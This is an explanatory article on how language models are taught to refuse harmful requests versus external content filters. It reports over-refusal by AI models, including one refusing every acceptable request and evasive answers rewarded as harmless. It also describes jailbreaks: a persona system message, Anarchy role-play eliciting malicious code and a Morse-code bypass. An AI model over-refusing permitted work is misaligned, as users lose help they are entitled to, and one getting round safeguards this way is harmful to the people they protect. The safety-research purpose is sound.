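2. People ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
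3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts from customers, and the reward model scored its answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To teach refusals, people write some first-stage answers that decline, and in the second stage they rank a refusal above a harmful answer.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

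P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a refusal scores 2 points more than bomb-making instructions, the reward model predicts that a labeller would choose the refusal about 88% of the time. In the third stage, OpenAI also subtracted a penalty when the model's answers differed greatly from the ones it would have given after the first stage. Without the penalty, the model might learn to write strange answers that happen to get high scores.

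Training a model on human feedback teaches it whatever people reward, which may not be refusal. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when training InstructGPT, even for potentially harmful requests, and left the harder design decisions to later work. For GPT-4, OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request.

Vague instructions to labellers can teach a model the wrong refusals. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which some labellers preferred replies that gave people considering self-harm the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped people elsewhere. In the same project, the first model trained on human safety rankings refused every acceptable request in the researchers' test. Only a third of the acceptable requests in the training data came with an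 example of a bad refusal, so the model had seen many more good refusals than bad ones. This happened even though safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's data.

### A classifier inside the training

OpenAI had similar trouble with GPT-4. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, although the request is acceptable. To control refusals more precisely, OpenAI added rule-based reward models, which are classifiers that grade the language model's replies during training.

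Each of these classifiers was GPT-4 itself, working from written instructions. It received a reply, usually the prompt as well, and a rubric written by people. A simple rubric has four options:

- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive one
- a reply containing disallowed content
- a safe reply that isn't a refusal

OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. It also had its models rewrite harmful prompts into very similar but acceptable ones, and used classifiers to check that GPT-4 answered them.

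This grader does much the same job as an output filter, but it runs before the model's release, not while customers use the model. An isolated mistake by the grader therefore affects one training example among thousands, while an output filter's mistake affects a user directly. A consistent mistake by the grader is worse than an isolated one because the model can learn it.

Mu and colleagues broke the rubric into small true-or-false statements, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply is judgemental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula adds the results to the ordinary reward:

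total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Most of the φs are these probabilities, and each w is the weight on its φ. The table uses invented figures for three replies to a request for bomb-making instructions. The weights are +1 for refusing, −2 for being judgemental and −4 for disallowed content.

| Reply | Reward model's score | Refuses | Judgemental | Disallowed content | Total reward |
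|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Instructions | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | −2.30 |

The reward model alone would have scored the instructions higher, but the rules reverse the order. A program looks for weights that make each better reply score at least 1 point more than each worse one.

The grader has to be accurate. Mu and colleagues' largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time on average, but their smallest was right only 44% of the time. In a blind review by the researchers, the rule-trained model that used the largest grader wrongly refused about 3% of acceptable requests, compared with about 15% for a model trained on corrected human rankings. But the rule-trained model also produced some unsafe replies, while the other produced none. The review covered only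 353 prompts.

### One distressed user, three designs

In *Doctor GPT-3*, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire tested GPT-3 with a pretend patient in 2020 for the health technology company Nabla. The patient said they felt very bad and wanted to kill themselves, then asked whether they should. According to the AI Incident Database, GPT-3 replied, "I think you should."

If a base model's output filter receives only the reply, it has four harmless words to classify, and the user will probably see them. The original content filter might have missed even explicit encouragement of self-harm, because OpenAI's definition of "unsafe" didn't mention it.

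The developer could send the question along with the reply. A filter with a self-harm category would then probably flag the text, but it might do so because of the question alone. It could therefore block "Please don't, and call someone you trust" as readily as the reply GPT-3 gave. A classifier trained to judge a reply in light of the question could avoid this.

If the filter blocks the reply, the user might see a notice that the application can't return a response, which is a cold answer to someone in danger. The application could instead ask the base model to try again, but Riera and colleagues found that GPT-3 could give opposite answers to the same input at a high temperature, so the second reply might be no better.

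**A trained refusal alone.** The user sees a reply written for their situation. Mu and colleagues wanted what they call a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's feelings and gently encourages them to get help, but declines to give a method. They compared three models' replies to a user who asked how to kill themselves:

| Training | Reply | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Sympathises, recommends professional help and gives an American hotline number | Less good, because the number is specific to one country |
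| With human safety rankings | Sympathises and suggests talking to someone | Less good, because it doesn't recommend professional help |
| With rule-based rewards | Sympathises, recommends a mental health professional and declines the request | Ideal |

None of these replies gives a method, so an output filter that checked only for harmful content would provide no basis for preferring one to another. The verdicts depend on the researchers' rules, which discouraged listing resources. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a different policy for ChatGPT, which now shows people local crisis resources.

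A trained model can also refuse too much. Under Mu and colleagues' policy, a model should help someone write a story in which a character dies by suicide, but an overcautious model might respond as if the writer were in danger.

The more serious risk is that the training stops working partway through a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. In this design, the user would see that answer because nothing else checks it.

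When both safeguards are used together, the user normally sees the same sympathetic reply as in the second design. If the model gives a dangerous answer late in a long conversation, the filter may stop it. But the filter may also flag a good reply because it discusses suicide, and the user would then get the cold notice instead. Both safeguards can also fail at once. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

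A system can send a flagged conversation to another model instead of blocking it, so the user still gets a reply. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which do more intermediate work before they answer.

### What each safeguard reads and returns

Some differences between the two safeguards come from how developers used filters in 2022, and others would remain in any design.

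| | External filter in 2022 | Trained refusal | Is the difference inherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text it works from | Often one message or answer | The conversation so far | No |
| Result | Scores or labels | A written reply | Yes |
| Who sets the strictness | OpenAI by default, or the application's developer | The company that trains the model | Mostly |
| Changing a rule | Immediate for a threshold, slow for a new category | Slow | Partly |
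| Cost and delay | An extra check each time | Mostly paid during training | Yes, but the size isn't |
| Counting errors | Every decision leaves a record | Someone has to interpret the replies | Partly |

A chatbot's model normally receives the conversation so far, because it needs that context to write the next reply. Filters often received less, so they could miss a worrying conversation if each message seemed harmless by itself. However, a developer can give a classifier the whole conversation, and the model can lack context too. OpenAI reports that, in tests, summaries giving ChatGPT additional safety context improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

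The two also differ in timing. An output filter can classify a finished answer, but a model that replies directly usually starts to help or refuse in its first few words, before it has written anything harmful. This matters most when the request looks innocent but the answer turns out to be harmful. It would matter less if the model drafted and checked its answer first.

The Moderation endpoint's scores gave more detail than a yes or no, but they couldn't comfort a user. To respond to a particular person's situation, an application needs either a stock message that fits or a model that can write a suitable reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to teach the model to recognise distress and calm a conversation down, which a filter alone can't do.

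### Who sets the rules, and how quickly they can change

A developer who finds a filter too strict can raise a threshold for one application. A trained refusal is part of the model, so it would apply to both the crime writers' site and the children's homework helper from the earlier example. OpenAI made the same point about GPT-4, saying that its trained refusals could affect every use of the model.

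Developers can give a model written instructions about what their application allows, which narrows the difference. But the model's training determines how well it follows those instructions, and people can also write instructions to get around its refusals.

The company that trains the model can adjust how readily it refuses. Mu and colleagues could make the model safer but more prone to over-refusal, or the reverse, by changing the ratio of requests to refuse to requests to answer in the training data. However, each change requires another training run and applies to everyone who uses the resulting model.

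In 2022, adding new rules to either safeguard was slow. Developers could change a threshold in seconds, but adding a category to the endpoint required definitions, labelled examples and more training. This delay isn't inherent to external filters, since a developer can add a rule to a classifier like Llama Guard by editing text.

Rule-based rewards speed up part of the work of changing how a model refuses. With human rankings, a change of policy can mean relabelling old data or collecting more. Mu and colleagues could instead rewrite a rule and refit the reward's weights on a laptop in a couple of minutes. They had labelled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. But the language model still had to be retrained with reinforcement learning before its behaviour changed, and someone then had to check that the retraining hadn't broken anything else.

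### Cost, delay and counting mistakes

A separate filter always adds some computation and delay, although a small classifier keeps both low. A trained refusal needs no second model at run time, and a short refusal takes less computation to generate than a long answer.

Training can also damage the model's other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some tasks, such as translating French into English, and they had to mix in more of the original training to limit the loss. Mu and colleagues, however, found little difference between their safety-trained models and the helpfulness-only one on four general tests. An external filter doesn't change the model's abilities, though it can block a good translation.

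A filter's errors are easier to count because each decision has a score or label that a developer can store. A trained model may refuse outright, help with part of the request, or answer a different question, so someone must first decide what counts as a refusal. Its reply to the same request can also vary from one attempt to the next.

Researchers often use another classifier to count unsafe replies, and the count depends on which one they use. Mu and colleagues gave their helpfulness-only model 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Their own grader classified 31% of the replies as unsafe, compared with 26% for a classifier similar to OpenAI's endpoint and 14% for Llama Guard 2.

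A company could narrow this gap by, for instance, training its model to mark each refusal with a code, which would make refusals easy to count. Someone would still have to read replies to find the harmful answers that the model should have refused, just as someone must read text to find what a filter missed.

### Can one failure defeat both?

Having two safeguards is useful mainly because they may fail on different texts. Mu and colleagues describe a long conversation in which a user had the model play a character called Anarchy and then asked for malicious code. The helpfulness-only model wrote it. The role-play doesn't affect an output filter that receives only the code, so the filter could still catch the code if it had a suitable category. OpenAI's endpoint had no such category in 2022.

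How much the second safeguard helps depends on how far the failures overlap. Suppose a trained model gives harmful answers to 200 of 10,000 dangerous requests, and a filter misses 20% of harmful answers in general. If the failures are unrelated, about 40 harmful answers reach users. If the cases that defeat the model are also hard for the filter, so that it misses 60% of them, 120 get through. (All these figures are invented.)

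OpenAI's methods give some reason to expect the model and the filter to miss some of the same messages. For GPT-4, OpenAI used its Moderation API, along with GPT-4 and human reviewers, to sort customers' prompts into categories for refusal training. Mu and colleagues also used a moderation classifier to help select their safety prompts. If the classifier consistently misses a kind of hateful message, the model may get less practice at refusing it, and a filter based on the same classifier will miss it too. OpenAI partly guarded against this by adding prompts from staff and outside testers who had tried to make the model misbehave.

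A company can reduce this overlap by using different data and different labellers for each safeguard. It probably can't remove the overlap entirely, because a new slang term for a drug, for example, may be missing from both datasets.

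## Why did developers turn to trained refusals?

The best-supported explanation is that training on human preferences made language models much more useful, but they also followed harmful instructions, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had to train them to decline some requests. No laboratory appears to have published a single explanation for the change, but OpenAI stated some reasons in 2022 and 2023, including its customers' preferences and the fact that a safer model leaves less for its classifiers to catch. Two other reasons, the side effects of toxicity classifiers and the bluntness of blocking a message, are mostly inferences.

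### Customers preferred the trained models

When OpenAI made InstructGPT the API's default in January 2022, it wrote that fine-tuning models "with humans in the loop" was a powerful tool for improving their safety and reliability. That March, OpenAI reported that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" InstructGPT to the base GPT-3 models. It said it had started the project to make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, rather than for commercial reasons. Customers liked models that stayed on task and were less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text. They could also write shorter prompts, because InstructGPT needed fewer worked examples.

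Ouyang and colleagues' measurements support the claim about usefulness. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was also given a few worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

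OpenAI's contractors made these judgements, following OpenAI's instructions. But a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

The safety gains were much smaller. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT and GPT-3 on the half-sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, but the two models were about equally toxic without it. InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes.

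Sexual, violent and demeaning outputs were too rare on customers' ordinary prompts to show a reliable difference between the models. The least toxic model in the toxicity experiment had been trained only to imitate human demonstrations, without the later reinforcement learning, and labellers liked its continuations least. These results may mean that it wrote very short or broken text.

Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI made InstructGPT the default because it was much less likely than GPT-3 to go off the rails. Customers may well have found this, since a model that stays on task produces fewer surprises of every kind. But the published evidence that InstructGPT was more useful was far stronger than the evidence that it was less toxic.

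### A model that obeys needs to know when not to

InstructGPT usually followed the user's instructions even if the result could cause harm, which is the problem refusals address. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Fortune also noted that someone could easily make such an obedient model more racist or sexist.

Base models followed instructions poorly, which partly protected against misuse. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it replied with more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. A user who asked for a threatening letter would probably also have had more success with InstructGPT.

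Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method could also train models to refuse, and that they planned to try this. They had not yet done so, partly because harm depends on context. Toxic text, for example, can be useful for training a toxicity classifier. OpenAI had used GPT-3 to write posts about self-harm for the Moderation classifier, and a model that refused such requests would have been less useful.

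Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, made harmlessness an explicit training goal in work it published in April 2022. *Constitutional AI*, a paper Anthropic published later that year, summarises the method. Crowdworkers compared two responses to a prompt, choosing the more helpful one for one dataset and the more harmless one for another. For the harmlessness dataset, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Models trained on both datasets were significantly more harmless than models trained on the helpfulness data alone.

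In Anthropic's comparison of two models, training for helpfulness was not enough to make a model harmless. This is better evidence for training harmlessness directly than the comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3, because both of Anthropic's models had learned from human preferences. They differed mainly in whether those preferences included harmlessness.

Rewarding harmlessness can encourage evasion, because an evasive answer is usually harmless. If someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a labeller who has to pick the more harmless of two replies might choose "I'd rather not discuss that" over a useful safety warning. A model trained on many such choices would learn to dodge questions. OpenAI had to guard against this when it trained GPT-4. It cites Anthropic's April 2022 paper when describing the released GPT-4 as fine-tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness, so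 Anthropic's work probably influenced OpenAI's approach.

### The 82% figure

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) comes closest to a general explanation. It states that safety in the model itself "reduces the burden" on other safeguards, such as monitoring and classifiers built into a product. If the model rarely writes anything harmful, the classifier has less to catch.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. This is a relative reduction, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 40 of 100 such requests (an invented figure), GPT-4 would have answered about seven. GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. It produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on *RealToxicityPrompts*, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

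These gains did not make the model less popular. OpenAI showed labellers answers to 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and the API without telling them which model had written each one. The labellers preferred GPT-4's answers to an earlier GPT-3.5 version's on 70.2% of prompts, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 61.1%.

The 82% figure is weaker evidence for trained refusals than it looks, for several reasons:

- GPT-3.5 had also learned from human feedback. The figure therefore compares an older trained model with a newer one, not a trained model with a filtered base model.
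- Refusal training was not the only change. GPT-4 was more capable, and OpenAI had removed some erotic text from its training data.
- The result comes from OpenAI's internal evaluations, which used prompts chosen to be difficult. The rate in ordinary use could be very different.
- OpenAI used classifiers as well as people to identify disallowed answers. One of its charts counts how often the Moderation endpoint flagged each model's output, so harmful text that the endpoint tends to miss would not have counted against either model.

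The figure also came too late to explain why OpenAI chose this approach. But it helps explain why the company kept it, because refusals had improved a great deal in one generation of models while labellers' overall preference for the answers had also risen.

### What toxicity classifiers did to language models

Developers turned to trained refusals partly because the alternatives had side effects, though OpenAI did not give this as its own reason. Two 2021 studies found that using classifiers to reduce toxicity made language models worse at handling text by or about marginalised groups.

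Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters at the AI company DeepMind:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed web documents that Perspective scored as toxic and trained new models on the rest. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents.
- **Filtering the output.** The model wrote up to four continuations, stopping as soon as a separate classifier gave one a very low toxicity score. If none scored low enough, the system returned the least toxic.
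- **Steering.** A classifier nudged the model's internal calculations away from toxic text while it was writing.

They measured the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, as Gehman and colleagues had done.

| Method | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training-data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
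| Strictest training-data filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |

All the methods worked, and the output filter worked best on its own. Human raters also found the treated models less toxic.

To find the side effects, Welbl and colleagues measured loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of real text. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. With the strictest training-data filter, the model's loss rose to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

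Filtering the training data raised the model's loss on every group's text, but by different amounts. Before filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it predicted text about women less well than text about men. Text about Hispanic Americans originally had the lowest loss of any ethnic group in the test, but its loss rose the most. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in the English more typical of white Americans.

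The output filter appeared to do little damage. It raised the loss by between 0.09 and 0.13 for every group. But Welbl and colleagues warn that this measure can hide severe bias. Suppose a filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least ε. The filter can then cut the text's probability to no less than ε times its original value, so for a text of n tokens the loss per token rises by at most:

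−ln(ε) / n

If the filter blocked 99 of every 100 texts about female actors, ε would be 0.01, and the loss on a 50-token text would rise by at most 0.09. The average loss would hardly change, even though users would almost never see a text about a female actor.

The same study found that a classifier can be unreliable once a model has become less toxic. After Welbl and colleagues applied strong measures to reduce toxicity, people judged most of the continuations with high Perspective scores to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

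A filter behind a well-trained chatbot has a similar problem, because there is less harmful text to catch but just as much harmless text that looks suspicious. In the earlier example of a filter for all undesired categories, having 82% fewer undesired texts would lower precision from about 76% to about 36% if the filter's error rates stayed the same.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues found larger side effects in GPT-2. They tested an output filter, two kinds of steering, and fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so it also rises as a model's predictions get worse. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

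Stronger steering widened the gaps. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and under the strongest setting of the other steering method it was almost 400 times as high.

The researchers also had crowdworkers compare continuations of the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each kind of English. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations tended to change the subject when the opening was in African-American English. Such failures could make people hide their identity or change how they write to get a sensible answer. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

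They trace the damage to the training labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English may mislabel it as abuse, and many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the groups' names with toxicity. Any method that relies on the classifier can make the same mistake.

These studies give good reason not to apply toxicity classifiers too aggressively, but they don't explain the turn to trained refusals well. One of the methods that caused damage was fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. Trained refusals also depend on human labels. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback for InstructGPT, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one contractor judged each comparison. Neither study tested RLHF, so neither could show that it would treat groups more fairly.

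The dates don't fit well either. By January 2022 InstructGPT had been in beta testing for more than a year, so the test began before Xu and colleagues published their paper in April 2021. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI do cite both studies as examples of well-intentioned changes with side effects, but don't give them as the reason for choosing human feedback.

### Classifiers moved into the training data

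OpenAI continued to use one of the methods that Welbl and colleagues had criticised, filtering the training data of later models with its in-house classifiers. It used its new toxicity measures to check the effects. For GPT-4, it used classifiers and a word list to find documents likely to contain inappropriate erotic text, and removed them before training. These classifiers were probably closely related to the one behind the Moderation endpoint, since OpenAI cites the same source for them as for its content taxonomy.

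This use of a classifier has different drawbacks from filtering a customer's output. As with a grader used during training, the main danger is a consistent mistake. If the classifier keeps removing harmless love stories about gay couples, the model has fewer to learn from, and a customer can't restore them by raising a threshold. Welbl and colleagues also found that the F1 score of a toxicity detector built on their model's internal representations fell from 0.78 to 0.73 after strict filtering, so a model that has seen less abuse may be slightly worse at recognising it.

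OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 had a narrower target than Welbl and colleagues' filters, so its side effects may have been smaller. The company doesn't appear to have published measurements of those effects.

Trained refusals were partly a product of the earlier work on filters. OpenAI also used the Moderation endpoint to help sort prompts for GPT-4's refusal training and to keep disturbing text away from contractors working on ordinary tasks.

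### A reply instead of a blocked message

An external filter can only withhold text, so an application needs something else to show the user. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), a chatbot with a separate safety classifier responded to a flagged reply by changing the subject at random. This was fairly safe, with raters judging one such chatbot acceptable 87.2% of the time, or 92.2% when it also had a classifier for sensitive topics. But a random change of subject is a strange reply to a serious question.

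The same researchers tried training the behaviour into the model. They took conversations that the classifier had flagged, replaced half of the replies with changes of subject, and discarded the rest. A model trained on this data triggered the classifier much less often and was only slightly worse at predicting text. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes how Meta later did something similar for its chatbot BlenderBot. Its model learned to produce safe stock replies by itself, which made it much safer without making it too much worse at conversation.

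These experiments led to fewer unsafe replies, but the safe ones were still stock phrases. A model gets better at declining only if people show it good refusals or reward them. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, and also had its contractors reward suitable answers to sensitive questions about medicine or law. The reported 29% improvement on sensitive requests is probably the most relevant evidence, because OpenAI's policy often called for a careful answer, which a filter can't write.

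OpenAI doesn't appear to have given this as a reason for adopting trained refusals, but it is plausible, particularly for ChatGPT. GPT-3's customers could hide a failed completion and request another, while a person in a conversation expects a reply to every message.

### What companies gave up

The drawback of trained refusals is that they are harder to inspect, verify, and adjust for one customer. The tendency to refuse is spread across the same billions of parameters that produce every other answer, so nobody can identify the setting that caused a particular refusal.

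Filters are only somewhat easier to inspect than trained refusals, because modern filters are also neural networks. OpenAI's staff discovered the Moderation classifier's reaction to the "#" symbol only by experiment, though they could change a text and see how a single score changed.

Trained refusals are also hard to adjust, which is a more serious problem because they can affect every customer's product. In 2021 Latitude could build a filter for AI Dungeon with its own rules, although the first version worked badly. If a model's training discourages violent scenes, a company that rents access to it can only ask for them in its instructions, which may not work.

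Customers can also get around the training with a system message, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message and sets the model's behaviour. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message told GPT-4 that, "for academic purposes", it held the views of an incel, a member of an online subculture hostile to women. GPT-4 then described women as selfish and shallow. OpenAI called using the system message this way one of the most effective ways of breaking the model at the time.

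OpenAI also collected training data from labellers who tried to get around GPT-4's refusals. This made the model more robust but did not stop such attacks, and OpenAI described its safeguards as "brittle". Most of its tests were in English, so they provided little evidence about refusals in other languages.

Trained refusals are hard to verify because a refusal that works for one wording may fail for another. OpenAI found that GPT-4 sometimes agreed to generate images requested in Morse code after refusing the same request in English. The engineer Shane Jones had been the first to report this publicly. A text classifier might also have missed the Morse code, but a company that learned of the trick could have added a rule against such messages without retraining the model.

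## Did trained refusals replace external filters?

Trained refusals did not replace external filters. OpenAI and Anthropic still use both, and Anthropic's newest public model relies on external classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Both safeguards have changed, though. OpenAI now trains its models to give a safe partial answer where they might once have refused, and some newer filters apply a written policy instead of fixed categories.

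ChatGPT has combined trained refusals with an external filter since its launch in November 2022. When OpenAI detects problematic content, it typically warns the user or stops the model from responding. It may also prevent the user from sharing the chat, and in rare cases it bans the account, which a refusal can't do. OpenAI also uses the Moderation endpoint to check GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build.

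### Refusing harmless requests

An early complaint about trained refusals was that models also refused harmless requests. XSTest, a test set that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, checks for this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. A model that has learned to refuse any request containing "kill" will wrongly refuse this one.

Over-refusal rates today vary by model and test. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity in Claude Code, its programming tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

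The rates can be far higher for models that take audio. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested such models on harmless queries that seem harmful, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them. The average rate fell for every model when the researchers also described the background in text, which suggests that the models had underused the context in the recordings. The queries were meant to provoke mistakes, so the figures don't show how often the models refuse ordinary requests. They also can't be applied to text chat.

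Researchers are still training models not to refuse harmless requests. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), a model's reward on harmless prompts is the average of a helpfulness score and a second score that discourages refusals. The paper also includes a scale for the severity of a refusal, on which a direct answer gets a 1 and a reply that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests gets a 5.

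### Safe partial answers

A model that can only answer or refuse has to guess what the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates this with o3, an OpenAI model trained on refusals. o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious and answered the other in full.

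For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI used a method called safe-completions, which focuses on whether the answer is safe. Under its earlier policy on wrongdoing, models were supposed to refuse anything too close to a request for advice or instructions. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can therefore give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not a guide. Intent still matters. The model should refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if it could give the same general information to someone else.

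OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples of three responses: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining the refusal well or offering a useful alternative. The table shows invented scores for four replies to a dangerous request.

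| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General answer with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards add scores together, so a very high score on one measure could make up for a penalty on another. With multiplication, a seriously unsafe reply gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal gets very little, so training favors replies that offer something better. But the slightly unsafe answer in the second row still gets much more reward than the bare refusal, so the method works well only if the model learns to write good alternatives.

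Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two pairs of models. They trained the first pair, which was similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, which also differ in many other respects. Human reviewers judged the replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which reply.

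| Comparison | Training | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

The rest of the helpfulness judgements were ties. In a separate test, a reasoning model graded responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 on safety by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. In the matched pair, safe-completions also improved safety on the unclear prompts but slightly reduced it on malicious prompts about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, as one would expect from a reward that penalises minor violations lightly.

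The automatic helpfulness scores somewhat favour the new method by design. On their scale of 1 to 4, a bare refusal gets a 1 and a refusal with safety advice gets a 2, so a model that always adds some advice will score higher even if the user doesn't want it. The human reviewers' preference is better evidence because they compared the replies directly. However, OpenAI ran or commissioned all of these tests.

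GPT-5 Thinking's failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the researchers rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI has continued in this direction. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at not refusing harmless ones. Other researchers are also trying to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the model's decision to refuse but makes the reply more explanatory and constructive.

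One side effect is that an output filter may flag these replies more often than bare refusals, because they discuss the danger.

### Filters that apply a written policy

The Moderation endpoint learned its categories, eight in 2022 and 13 now, from labelled examples. A developer who wants another category has to wait for OpenAI to add it or use a different tool. In October 2025 OpenAI released such a tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes that anyone can download and modify. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the developer supplies a written policy when the model runs, and the model reasons about how to classify text under that policy. Llama Guard had already let developers rewrite its list of forbidden content. With gpt-oss-safeguard, developers can also read the model's reasoning and set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard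 technical report* (2025).

Suppose a forum for a fantasy game wants to ban swearing but allow players to describe killing monsters. Neither rule fits the endpoint's categories. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum's staff could write both rules in a paragraph. If the swearing rule flagged a character's name, they could add an exception and recheck the same messages without retraining the model.

This lets developers decide what counts as undesired, which OpenAI decided for them in 2022, but they also have to write good definitions. A rule against "offensive jokes" is as vague for a reasoning model as it was for human labellers, and the staff would still need some labelled messages to check how often the model applied the rule correctly.

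The accuracy figures are modest. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. These percentages aren't comparable with the accuracy of a filter that answers one yes-or-no question. According to TechInformed, OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

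Reasoning also takes time and computation, so checking every message this way can be impractical. OpenAI has a similar internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and Maginative reports that the company used up to 16% of its total computation for safety reasoning in some recent launches. A developer could save money by running a small classifier on everything and a reasoning model only on what the classifier flags. In the earlier example of 100,000 texts, the reasoning model would check only 1,151. It could remove many of the 998 false alarms, but it would not receive the 17 hateful texts that the classifier missed.

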